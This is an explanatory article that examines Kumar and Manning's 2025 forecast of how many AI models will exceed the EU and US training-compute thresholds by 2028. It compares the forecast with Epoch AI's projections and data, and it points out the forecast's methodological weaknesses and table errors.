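# Forecasting how many AI models will exceed regulatory compute thresholds: Kumar and Manning's projection to 2028

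## What the forecast counts and what it predicts

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Some governments use training compute to decide which models face extra duties. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and was 10^26 FLOP in the United States' AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules. The number of models above a threshold determines how much work the rule creates for developers and regulators, and that number rises every year even if the law stays the same.

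In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models will have passed a given amount of training compute in each year from 2025 to 2028. Iyngkarran Kumar is at the University of Edinburgh, and Sam Manning is at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an AI policy research organisation. The project began on a GovAI fellowship. They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 21 April 2025 and presented it as a poster at a workshop on technical AI governance at ICML 2025, a large machine-learning conference. They later published a journal version.

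Kumar and Manning expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with a median of 81. These ranges are 90% prediction intervals, so 5% of the simulated outcomes fall below the lower figure and 5% above the upper one. In each case the top of the range is about three times the bottom. The counts are cumulative, so they include GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and every other qualifying model released up to December 2028. The models above 10^26 are also included in the larger count and, going by the medians, make up about half of it.

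### Training compute as a first filter

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, roughly twice the EU threshold. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100, a common training chip of that period, can execute 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, training GPT-4 would take 110,000 such chips one week, or 11,000 chips ten weeks. Large training runs typically reach only 30 to 50% of a chip's peak speed, so the real requirement would be two to three times as many chips, or as much time. FLOP here means the total number of operations, while FLOP per second, which some rules also use, measures a chip's speed.

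Comparisons of training compute usually use orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, so the step from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP is one OOM. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about 22 times as much as GPT-4, or 1.3 OOM more. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the training compute of notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, training compute rises by one OOM about every year and a half, and a fixed threshold that only the largest models exceed today will soon be well below the compute of the largest models.

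Lawmakers favor compute mainly because developers can estimate it before they train a model, when its capabilities can't yet be tested. A developer has to book chips before a large training run, so it knows roughly how much compute the run will take. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore ask developers to make the estimate before they start.

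Compute also correlates with capability. Researchers have found scaling laws, under which a model's prediction error falls as its training compute rises, and models with lower error tend to be more capable. Heim and Koessler add that training compute is easy to calculate, that outsiders such as cloud providers can check it, and that it is proportional to cost, so a high threshold exempts small developers.

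Compute is not a good measure of danger, as its defenders acknowledge. The Commission calls it an imperfect proxy. Heim and Koessler want it used only as an initial filter to pick out models for closer evaluation, with the choice of safeguards depending mostly on the results. One of their reasons is that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so the level of risk at a fixed threshold changes over time. *Beyond Training* (2026) supports thresholds as a pre-screen at the training stage, but objects that they leave out inference, the compute a model uses to answer questions after release. A forecast of how many models will cross the threshold is therefore a forecast of how many a regulator will have to examine, not of how many will be dangerous.

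### Which models count

Kumar and Manning forecast publicly released models of the kind that Epoch records in its Notable Models dataset. That dataset is a subset of a bigger database: Epoch AI's *Records* lists 3,731 models, of which 1,128 are notable and 1,429 have a figure for training compute. As of June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it meets any one of these criteria:

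- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
- more than one million monthly active users;
- state-of-the-art performance, normally on a recognised benchmark;
- historical significance of a similar order;
- a judgement by Epoch's staff that the model is at least as notable as the rest.

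Epoch's thresholds were lower when the forecast came out. As late as September 2025, they were 1,000 citations and a flat $1 million. The change matters when comparing the forecast with today's database, because the 1% rule raises the cost threshold as frontier training runs get more expensive. On the same hardware, a model trained with less than 1% of the largest run's compute no longer qualifies on cost, however expensive it is.

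Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses the same data, warns that the dataset is manually curated and is not a census of AI models. Most of the missing models are small. The largest models qualify on the day of release because they cost a great deal and often set records, while a small model may take years to gain enough citations or users. Epoch also adds prominent releases within days but can take months to add obscure ones. Some qualifying models have no compute estimate because their developers published too little information.

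According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch knew of at least 324 models in May 2025 that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, a level more than three orders of magnitude below the largest training run at the time. Only 156 of them were notable, and 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. Counting just those 84 would give a total that was too low by a factor of almost four. Close to the frontier the undercount mostly disappears, because nearly every model there meets at least one notability criterion.

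This matters for the 2028 figures because 10^25 FLOP will by then be far below the frontier. Epoch's median projection has the first models above 10^28 FLOP appearing in 2028, which would put the EU threshold three orders of magnitude below the frontier, about where 10^23 was in 2025. Kumar and Manning use the same dataset to estimate how compute is distributed across models, so their projection also leaves out any models the dataset is missing at that distance. Their median of 165 is therefore biased low. The median of 81 for 10^26 probably is too, though by less. Multiplying 165 by four would overcorrect, because part of that total is models from 2023 to 2025, when a run of 10^25 FLOP was still large enough to attract attention.

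Each model in the count represents one large training run. Developers and outsiders produce many variants of a model by training it a little further, and Epoch does not count these separately. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is one entry regardless of how many fine-tuned versions exist. Epoch's own projection counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the Chinese company DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further. The Commission similarly treats the large pre-training run, in which a model acquires its general abilities, as the start of the model's life, and whatever the same developer does afterwards as part of the same model. A regulator who counted each deployed variant would arrive at a much larger number than any of these forecasts. The count also excludes models that a company never reveals.

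### How Epoch estimates compute

Few developers of frontier models now state their training compute, so most of the figures behind the forecast are estimates. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how the staff make them.

Where the developer has disclosed the size of the model and of its training data, Epoch counts the operations. For each token (a word or a piece of one), a language model performs about two operations per parameter to produce its output, parameters being the adjustable numbers that make up the model. Working out how to correct those parameters takes about four more. This gives the usual rule of thumb:

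training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens × passes over the data

Meta's Llama 2-70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on one pass through 2 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Some newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those.

Epoch's other direct method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chip's peak speed and the share of that peak that the run achieved. For Llama 2-70B, Meta reported about 1.72 million chip-hours on A100s. At an assumed 40% of peak speed, this gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, within 10% of the first method's figure. Llama 2 is one of the best-documented models in the database, though, and the two methods usually agree less closely.

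When a developer discloses neither, Epoch estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose compute it knows, then reads off the compute corresponding to the undocumented model's score. It uses the median across benchmarks as its estimate. To test the method, Epoch hid the compute of models it had figures for and estimated it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0.

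An error of that size, though harmless on a chart that spans ten orders of magnitude, can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. One of the test cases was Qwen-2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its true training compute is 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold, but the benchmark method gave 1.5 × 10^25, above it. Epoch does not apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which use extra compute while answering, because their scores may relate differently to training compute.

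Epoch labels each record in the database by confidence. "Confident" means that the true value has a 90% probability of being within a factor of 3 of the estimate in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. Epoch gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate because the figure rests on secondhand reports about the chips and the training time. Epoch also names GPT-4 as the first model above 10^25 FLOP, but a factor of 31, taken literally, would allow anything from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That range is probably too wide, and Epoch's separate list of models above 10^25 FLOP puts GPT-4 in a middle category, "low-precision".

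### How firm a single entry is

The mid-2025 version of that list has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP. Nine are labeled "high-precision". Eight have no numerical estimate, only an argument that they must be above the threshold. Six have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, so a small correction could put them below it.

Inflection-2.5, from the start-up Inflection AI, is one of those six. The company said that it had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which by Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 comes to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the line. But the company had reported 1.0 × 10^25 for its predecessor, Inflection-2, and the newer model scored better on a range of benchmarks. Epoch assumed that the newer one had taken at least as much compute and entered it at 1.0 × 10^25. Two reasonable readings of the evidence give opposite answers. (The AI Act's presumption also applies only to models *above* 10^25, so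 even Epoch's reading puts this one exactly on the boundary.)

Epoch estimates that training Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and lists 1.5 × 10^26 in the model's entry. The model is almost certainly over the EU threshold, but whether to count it among models above 10^26 FLOP is close to a guess.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 is one of the eight models without a compute estimate. Epoch includes it because it performed better than GPT-4.5, which the list puts at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and because OpenAI had more hardware by the time it released GPT-4.1. This is plausible but fairly weak evidence, since better algorithms can also raise performance. For that reason, Epoch declined to estimate the compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from its scores. The estimate would be too high because a later model needs less compute to reach the same score.

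Epoch also names 22 models that it believes used less than 10^25 FLOP, though it cannot rule out that they used more. In mid-2025, the number of models above the EU threshold would have been nine counting only the high-precision entries, or 55 including every candidate.

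## How the forecast is built, step by step

Kumar and Manning first estimate how much compute the world will have for AI in a given year. They take the part that goes into training models for release, decide how much of that the largest model gets, and divide the rest among smaller ones. The number of models is how many fit within this compute budget. They fit the historical parts of the forecast to models released from 2017 to 2023, starting with the year the Transformer design behind most of today's frontier models first appeared. They leave out 2024 because the dataset was still missing many of that year's smaller models.

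Every step involves a judgement call. Kumar and Manning reran the forecast, changing several of these choices one at a time. The median number of models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028 was 165 in the baseline and ranged from 137 to 359 in the reruns.

### Step 1: how fast AI compute grows

The baseline growth rate is a weighted average of two rates. The first is the historical growth of total training compute in the Notable Models dataset, 6.3-fold a year. The second, 3.4-fold a year, comes from Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress. Kumar and Manning give Dean's rate three times the weight of the historical one, a choice they admit is subjective. The result is 0.25 × 6.3 + 0.75 × 3.4 ≈ 4.1-fold a year, or about 0.6 orders of magnitude.

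With equal weights, growth is about 4.9-fold a year and the 2028 median rises from 165 to 195. With only a tenth of the weight on history, the median falls to 150. These changes are modest given how quickly differences in growth rates compound. Equal weights more than double the projected training compute in 2028 but raise the number of models by only 18%.

Kumar and Manning use the 3.4 as the growth rate of all AI compute, but Dean calculated it for the leading AI company. Dean expects the world's stock of AI chips, measured by computing power, to grow 2.25-fold a year, as chips get 1.35 times as efficient and production grows 1.65-fold. The leading company's share of that stock grows another 1.5-fold a year, and 2.25 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4. Evidence from after the forecast also suggests that the two rates differ. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of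 2025, a larger share than a year earlier, and its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips at 2.5-fold a year.

Replacing 3.4 with 2.25 would cut the combined rate to about 3.3-fold a year and push the 2028 median below 150. That would probably be an overcorrection, because the forecast depends on the compute of developers who train large models, and Dean expects their share of the world's compute to grow. In Dean's projection, the combined share of OpenAI, xAI, the frontier AI efforts at Google and Meta, and China's developers rises from about 19% at the end of 2024 to 66% at the end of 2027, which is also 1.5-fold a year. So 3.4 is a reasonable figure for the top companies, but too high for the universities and smaller firms that train many of the other notable models.

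The forecast is less certain in its final year. Dean's projection stops in December 2027, and Dean expects limits on chip manufacturing to slow production growth after that, from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year, but Kumar and Manning use a constant rate.

### Step 2: the share that goes to training

Developers use only part of the world's AI compute to train models they release. The rest goes to answering users' questions, running experiments and generating training data. Kumar and Manning assume that training takes 40% of compute in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They slightly adjusted Dean's figures for a leading company, in which training stays at 40% until the end of 2026 and then falls from 30% to 20% during 2027.

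The estimate of the training share has less support than the growth rate. Dean calls the section on compute use a best guess rather than an informed forecast. The fall in 2027 depends on the AI 2027 scenario, in which the leading company moves its chips from training to automated AI research. A reader who doesn't expect that has little reason to lower the share in 2027.

Published estimates of training's share of compute also vary widely. In GATE, Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy, training takes about 90% of compute in 2024 and 2025 and 70% from 2026 to 2028. With these shares, the 2028 median is 221. Kumar and Manning suggest that GATE's training share may include experiments, which would explain part of the gap. Epoch AI warns in GATE's documentation that the model's outputs depend on its assumptions and aren't Epoch's own forecasts, and that its numbers are much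 less reliable than its qualitative results. Later evidence suggests a smaller share. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final runs of OpenAI's released models took about 10% of its research and development compute budget in 2024.

The starting point accounts for 23 of the 56 extra models that bring the 2028 count to 221. At the end of 2024, the GATE version already has 46 models above 10^25 FLOP, against 23 in the baseline. Kumar and Manning fix the largest model of 2024 at the size of GPT-4o, so extra compute in that year can only go into more models, and doubling the budget doubles the count.

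### Step 3: the largest model's share

The largest model share (LMS) is the fraction of a year's total training compute used to train that year's largest model. Multiplying the LMS by the total from the first two steps gives the largest model's training compute.

The historical values vary a lot. The LMS was about 0.46 in 2020, when OpenAI trained GPT-3, 0.15 in 2022 and 0.37 in 2023. Kumar and Manning dropped the 2018 value and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo family of game-playing systems as outliers. With so little data, they draw the LMS for 2025 to 2028 at random from a log-normal distribution, in which low values are more common than high ones, and redraw any value outside the range from 0.05 to 0.5. They based the upper limit on GPT-3. They set the lower limit at only a third of the 2022 value because small values have such a strong effect on the count. When the largest model uses a small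 share of the compute, a lot is left for other models, and each of those needs less of it.

If every LMS value between 0.05 and 0.5 is equally likely, the typical LMS is higher and the 2028 median falls to 137. The top of the 90% interval falls only from 306 to 287, because both distributions include the low values that produce very large counts. Raising the lower limit to 0.15 would reduce the upper tail more, but it would mean relying on a handful of past years.

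### Step 4: dividing compute by model size

For each year from 2017 to 2023, Kumar and Manning rank the models by size, meaning training compute, and add up the compute that went to all models up to a given size. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, the result is close to a straight line. Let *m* be a model's size as a fraction of the year's largest, and *A(m)* the fraction of all training compute that went to models of size *m* or smaller. A straight line means that

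log *A(m)* = *k* log *m* + *b*

All models together use all the compute, so *A*(1) = 1. This forces *b* to be zero and leaves

*A(m)* = *m*^*k*

The exponent *k* is the allocation gradient. Models ten times larger get 10^*k* times as much compute in total. At *k* = 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest get 90% of the compute, the next factor of ten down gets 9%, and the one after that gets 0.9%. The historical fits are close to 1, and the baseline draws *k* uniformly from 0.9 to 1.1. Within that range, the top factor of ten gets between 87% and 92% of the compute.

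These fits use the Notable Models dataset, which misses many smaller models, so the true *k* is probably lower. Kumar and Manning test this by moving compute towards smaller models. With *k* between 0.5 and 0.7, the 2028 median rises to 359.

None of their other tests moves the median nearly as far, because small models need little compute. At *k* = 0.6, each tenfold step down in model compute cuts the total compute available by a factor of four but the compute needed per model by a factor of ten, so each step contains about 2.5 times as many models as the one above. At *k* = 1, every step contains the same number. The effect therefore grows as a threshold falls further behind the frontier. It is small for a threshold just below the largest models and large for 10^25 FLOP in 2028.

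The 359 is also above 306, the top of the baseline's 90% interval. That interval reflects uncertainty about *k* within the range the dataset suggests, but not the possibility that the dataset itself is misleading. The published interval is best treated as too narrow at the top for a count of all models, not just notable ones.

### Step 5: drawing the models and counting them

In the last step, Kumar and Manning convert compute into a number of models. Within each size band, they draw models at random until they have used up the band's compute. They then count the models that exceed each threshold and add that number to the count from earlier years. They repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times with new random values to get the medians and 90% intervals.

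In 2023, for example, total training compute in the dataset was 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP, and the largest model, Google's Gemini Ultra, used 5 × 10^25, so the LMS was 0.37. At *k* = 1, the method allocates 90% of the total, or about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, to models between 5 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25. A typical model in that band, halfway along a logarithmic scale, uses 5 × 10^24 × √10 ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the allocated compute is enough for about eight models. The dataset has 11. The estimate is the right order of magnitude but somewhat low, because the real models were smaller on average than the assumed typical one.

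### Why the count speeds up

A more general rule follows from the same arithmetic, although Kumar and Manning don't state it. Call the year's total training compute *T*. At *k* = 1, the top factor of ten has 0.9*T* to spend, and a typical model there costs LMS × *T* / √10. Dividing one by the other gives

models per factor of ten ≈ 0.9 × √10 / LMS ≈ 2.85 / LMS

The total cancels out. The next factor of ten down has a tenth of the compute and models that cost a tenth as much, so it holds the same number. (The 2.85 depends on what one takes as the typical size. If models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the larger ones pull up the average cost and the constant is closer to 2.3.)

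Kumar and Manning's appendix shows how strongly the LMS matters, using an imagined year with 10^30 FLOP of training compute. If the LMS is 0.05, the largest model uses 5 × 10^28 FLOP and each factor of ten in compute contains about 56 models. If it is 0.5, the largest model is ten times bigger and each factor of ten contains only about five. By the rule above, the first case has roughly 210 models above 10^25 FLOP and the second has 27. The second case's range covers one more factor of ten, but this does little to make up for having a tenth as many models in each.

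The rule also explains why the forecast adds more models each year than the year before. As compute grows, the largest run moves further above a fixed threshold, so more factors of ten lie between them, while the number of models within each factor of ten stays the same. Kumar and Manning expect about 15 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, and the largest run grows by about 0.6 orders of magnitude (about fourfold) each year. The number of models added should therefore rise by about nine (15 × 0.6) each year.

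Their medians for 10^25 FLOP follow this pattern closely. The cumulative count is 23 at the end of 2024, then 45, 77, 117 and 165 at the end of each year from 2025 to 2028. The yearly additions are 22, 32, 40 and 48, which grow by ten, eight and eight. When additions grow by a constant amount, the total rises faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential. Growth slows from 96% in 2025 to 41% in 2028, so extending the forecast beyond 2028 at a fixed percentage rate would give far too many models.

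### Results by year and threshold

The table below shows the cumulative counts with 10% and with 33% of the weight on the historical growth rate. Each count is written as [5th percentile, median, 95th percentile]. The baseline weight is 25%, so its medians fall between the medians for those two weights, closer to the 33% rows.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Weight on history | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
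|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 10% | [15, 20, 24] | [27, 41, 57] | [45, 71, 109] | [63, 106, 179] | [88, 150, 268] |
| 10^25 | 33% | [19, 24, 29] | [33, 48, 69] | [54, 84, 128] | [78, 129, 207] | [106, 178, 305] |
| 10^26 | 10% | [0, 0, 0] | [0, 5, 8] | [8, 18, 31] | [18, 36, 68] | [34, 64, 123] |
| 10^26 | 33% | [0, 0, 0] | [5, 8, 11] | [16, 26, 38] | [30, 53, 87] | [50, 87, 152] |
| 10^27 | 10% | [0, 0, 0] | [0, 0, 0] | [0, 0, 3] | [0, 4, 13] | [2, 15, 37] |
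| 10^27 | 33% | [0, 0, 0] | [0, 0, 0] | [0, 2, 5] | [3, 11, 25] | [13, 30, 57] |

With a threshold ten times higher, the number of models above it reaches the same count a little under two years later. With a 33% weight on history, for instance, 84 models are above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2026, and 87 are above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028.

The growth rate also matters much more for high thresholds. Raising it from 10% to 33% increases the 2028 median by 19% at 10^25 FLOP, 36% at 10^26 and 100% at 10^27. Slightly faster growth can double the gap between the frontier and a threshold it has only just passed, but makes little difference when the threshold is already far below the frontier.

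### Epoch's method as a comparison

Epoch AI's May 2025 projection takes the number of models as an input, whereas Kumar and Manning calculate it as the final result. Epoch extrapolates the size of the largest run from investment, chip price-performance and the length of training runs. It separately extrapolates the number of notable models released each year, which has grown 18% annually since 2010, and assigns each model a size from the historical distribution.

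Epoch's approach doesn't guarantee that the world can supply the compute for all those models, so its staff had to check. Their first version required an implausible amount of electricity in 2030, so they cut the assumed investment in that year's largest cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion in the median scenario. Kumar and Manning avoid this problem by fixing total compute first, but they then have to guess the training share and the LMS.

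The two methods agree reasonably well where they can be compared. In Epoch's median scenario, total training compute is about five times that of the largest run, for an LMS of about 0.2, well inside Kumar and Manning's range. Epoch also finds that counts grow more slowly than exponentially. But its median count is higher, reaching about 80 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2028, roughly a year before Kumar and Manning's does.

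In Epoch's own sensitivity tests, the spread of model sizes is also a major source of uncertainty. Using the distribution from 2010 instead of 2017 can change the projected counts by up to a factor of two. The total number of models has a large effect too, investment has a smaller one, and chip efficiency and training time have almost none. Better data on how many mid-sized models developers train would probably improve either forecast more than a better estimate of compute growth.

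### Errors in the April 2025 preprint

Several tables in Kumar and Manning's preprint contain slips. The headline medians are the same in the workshop version, but someone rebuilding the model could be misled by these:

- The results for GATE's training shares appear a second time, number for number, as results for a lower allocation gradient. The second table is almost certainly the wrong one. Its 2024 median is 46, double the baseline, which is what GATE's much higher training share should produce. A lower gradient moves compute away from the largest models, and in 2024 only models near the frontier were above 10^25 FLOP, so the count should have fallen slightly.
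- In the main text's table of compute by model size, the three smallest shares are fractions labelled as percentages, which makes them look a hundred times too small.
- The table for a 10% weight on historical growth has the weights reversed in its caption. Its counts are below the baseline, so the larger weight must be on Dean's slower rate.
- In the example with 10^30 FLOP, the listed average model sizes are ten times too small. The model counts are correct.
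- One appendix describes the baseline LMS as a uniform draw, although the baseline uses the log-normal one.

The duplicated table matters most, since it concerns the choice with the largest effect on the forecast.

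## Checking the forecast against the record

### The authors' own test

Kumar and Manning tested their method by retrodiction, running it on past years and comparing its output with the models in the dataset. The table shows the observed cumulative count for each year, followed by the simulated [5th percentile, median, 95th percentile].

| Threshold (FLOP) | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
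| 10^23 | 2 [0, 1, 4] | 9 [8, 13, 27] | 29 [19, 29, 60] | 54 [36, 54, 128] |
| 10^24 | 0 [0, 0, 0] | 3 [0, 2, 3] | 8 [3, 8, 10] | 19 [13, 22, 44] |
| 10^25 | 0 [0, 0, 0] | 0 [0, 0, 0] | 0 [0, 0, 0] | 4 [0, 4, 5] |

All twelve observed counts fall inside their intervals, but this is weaker evidence that the forecast's intervals will hold too than Kumar and Manning suggest when they call it considerable. Four of the twelve counts had to be zero. For example, training GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which was 46% of the training compute in 2020, so that year's total was too small for even one model of 10^24 FLOP. The other eight counts overlap, because a model from 2021 also appears in the counts for 2022 and 2023.

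The bigger problem is that the method's ranges for the largest model's share of compute (the LMS) and for the split between large and small models come from the same years used to test it. The test shows that the method can reproduce the data it was fitted to, which is much easier than predicting new data. The intervals are also wide enough that the observed counts could easily fall inside them. At 10^23 FLOP in 2023, the top of the interval is more than three times the bottom.

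The retrodiction also used a slightly different model from the forecast. It drew the LMS uniformly between 0.05 and 0.5, while the forecast draws it from a log-normal distribution that favors low values. This difference matters most near the frontier. From 2020 to 2023, the dataset has 7, 19, 16 and 11 models within a factor of ten of the largest run, an average of 13 a year. The retrodiction's medians were 12, 9, 9 and 9, too low in three of the four years. The forecast's version gives 14 to 16 a year, so the switch probably improved the forecast. Kumar and Manning instead justify the switch by saying they expect more developers to train at the largest scale.

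The result for the end of 2024 looks like a better test, because Kumar and Manning didn't fit the method to that year. The method gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch's list had 24 at the time. But Kumar and Manning had set the largest model's training compute in advance to that of GPT-4o, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the method predicted only how many models fell between 10^25 FLOP and that value, a range of less than a factor of four.

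Epoch AI ran a more demanding test on its own projection. It fitted the trend to data up to 2022 and predicted how many new models would appear in 2024. The predictions were off by an average of 5 models across the four highest thresholds, and by 8.5 when the data stopped at 2019. These are decent results, especially as 2019 was before GPT-3, but an error of 5 isn't trivial when fewer than 20 models above 10^25 FLOP came out in 2024. The test also extrapolated training compute directly, so it didn't check the projection's assumptions about investment.

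### How Epoch's projection compares

The headline figures in Epoch's May 2025 projection are for the start of each year, so the table moves them back one year to match Kumar and Manning's year-end figures. It covers models above 10^26 FLOP.

| End of year | Kumar and Manning | Epoch AI, median | Epoch AI, conservative to aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | [3, 7, 11] | about 10 | |
| 2026 | [12, 24, 38] | about 30 | about 10 to 80 |
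| 2027 | [27, 47, 81] | about 80 | |
| 2028 | [45, 81, 148] | | |
| 2029 | | 235 | 61 to 528 |

The medians are close until the end of 2026 and then diverge. In 2027, Epoch's median adds about 50 models and Kumar and Manning's adds 23. The largest training run grows faster in Epoch's projection, but this explains only a few of the extra models. It grows 4.6-fold a year in Epoch's projection and about 4.1-fold in Kumar and Manning's, with slower growth in 2027, when they cut the share of compute that goes to training.

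Most of the difference probably comes from how the two projections distribute models below the frontier. Epoch AI expects fewer models near the frontier than Kumar and Manning do, with 11 within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2030, and about eight in 2027 if the number grows by the assumed 11% a year. Its extra models must therefore be further below the frontier. In Epoch's projection, 10^26 FLOP is the frontier in 2025 but average for a notable model by 2030, so the most crowded part of the distribution reaches the threshold. Kumar and Manning's baseline has no such crowding because it puts about the same number of models in every factor of ten of compute.

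Epoch's conservative and aggressive scenarios show how much the number of models depends on investment and competition. In the conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters already under construction, spending on the largest cluster then levels off at about $30 billion, and only three models a year come near the frontier. In the aggressive one, the largest cluster costs $1 trillion by 2030 and more than 50 models are near the frontier. The scenarios give a range of 10 to 80 models for the end of 2026, much wider than Kumar and Manning's 12 to 38, which looks too narrow for a forecast that depends on the decisions of a few companies.

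The two projections agree early on, but both use the Notable Models dataset, so neither independently confirms the other. The number of new models in the dataset with known training compute has fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch attributes this mostly to delays in adding small models and to developers publishing less. If part of the fall is real, both projections are likely to be too high.

### Scoring 2025 and 2026

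The forecast for the end of 2025 was [32, 45, 64] models above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's list had 33 in June 2025, excluding 22 doubtful cases. It still had 33 in November 2026, so it can't provide a year-end count for 2025 or 2026.

Of the 33 models, 21 came out before 2025 and 12 in the first half of 2025, which gives some idea of the pace. Another 12 in the second half would have brought the total to 45, the forecast's median. The true number is very likely inside the forecast's interval, but exceeding the lower bound isn't much of an achievement, because Epoch had already counted 30 models by the middle of April 2025, just before the forecast came out.

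A strict count would be 30 rather than 33. It would exclude Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training, because the forecast covers only released models. It would also exclude OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. Epoch AI assumes in its cost estimates that OpenAI built these by training GPT-4o further, and its projection counts such models together with their base model.

The forecast looks less accurate at 10^26 FLOP, where it projected [3, 7, 11] models for the end of 2025. The only models with public estimates that high are Grok-3, its successor Grok 4 and, less certainly, Claude Opus 4. If xAI made Grok 4 by training Grok-3 further, the two count as one model.

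GPT-4.5 probably belongs on this list too. Epoch AI lists it at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. But to estimate its cost, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, and described this evidence as better than its evidence on FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, those chips would perform between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. Even so, the known total is only two to four, close to the bottom of the interval and well below the median of seven.

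That isn't enough to call the forecast wrong, because developers now disclose so little. Three of the 21 listed models from before 2025 have no numerical compute estimate, compared with five of the 12 from the first half of 2025. Those five include Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could well be above 10^26 FLOP. When Epoch lacks other data, it infers compute from benchmark scores, but this doesn't work for reasoning models, which most leading models now are. Data on the training compute of closed frontier models after early 2025 is limited, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

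For the end of 2026, the forecast is [51, 77, 119] models above 10^25 FLOP, [12, 24, 38] above 10^26 and [0, 2, 5] above 10^27. There appears to be no sound published count to compare this with. Anyone can filter Epoch AI's downloadable model database, which is updated daily, by training compute, but this would leave out every model without a compute estimate, so the result would be a minimum. A count above the forecast would therefore be strong evidence against it, while a count below it might only reflect missing data.

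### The largest training run

Because so few counts are available, the next best check is to examine the forecast's inputs. The easiest input to observe is the size of the largest training run. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run. It also estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

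Kumar and Manning don't publish a figure for the largest run in each year, but their inputs imply one. GPT-4o used about 10% of the 2024 compute total, which makes that total 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The total then grows 4.1-fold a year, and a typical draw for the largest model's share of it is 16%. This gives a largest run of roughly 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and 10^27 in 2026. Grok 4 was therefore about twice the expected size of the largest run for 2025 and half the expected size for 2026.

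Developers have had the hardware to train a model above 10^27 FLOP. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, Lee (2025) assumes that the site trains the models in parallel. Twenty such runs take about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the site could complete a single run of 10^27 FLOP in two and a half months. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A developer may well have trained a model above 10^27 FLOP without disclosing it.

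If nobody has trained a model above 10^27 FLOP, the count above that threshold is zero, which is still inside the forecast's interval. The counts above lower thresholds could be higher or lower as a result, depending on how much compute developers had and how they used it. By the rule of thumb that each factor of ten contains about 2.85 / LMS models, the central values give 18 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2026, compared with 17 in the forecast's median. If developers spent the same total on training but kept the largest run at 5 × 10^26, the LMS halves, so each factor of ten contains more models and the number rises to about 25. If total training compute was only half as large, the number falls to about 13.

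### Growth in compute

The forecast assumes that the compute used for AI grows 4.1-fold a year. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

Chip sales add to the world's stock of compute, while the forecast depends on growth in the compute that developers use. After a surge in sales like the one in 2023, the stock grows faster than sales for a while because it is still small relative to the new chips coming in. Epoch AI estimates that newly installed compute in 2025 was 2.7 times that of 2024, while the total stock tripled. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will gradually slow to that rate.

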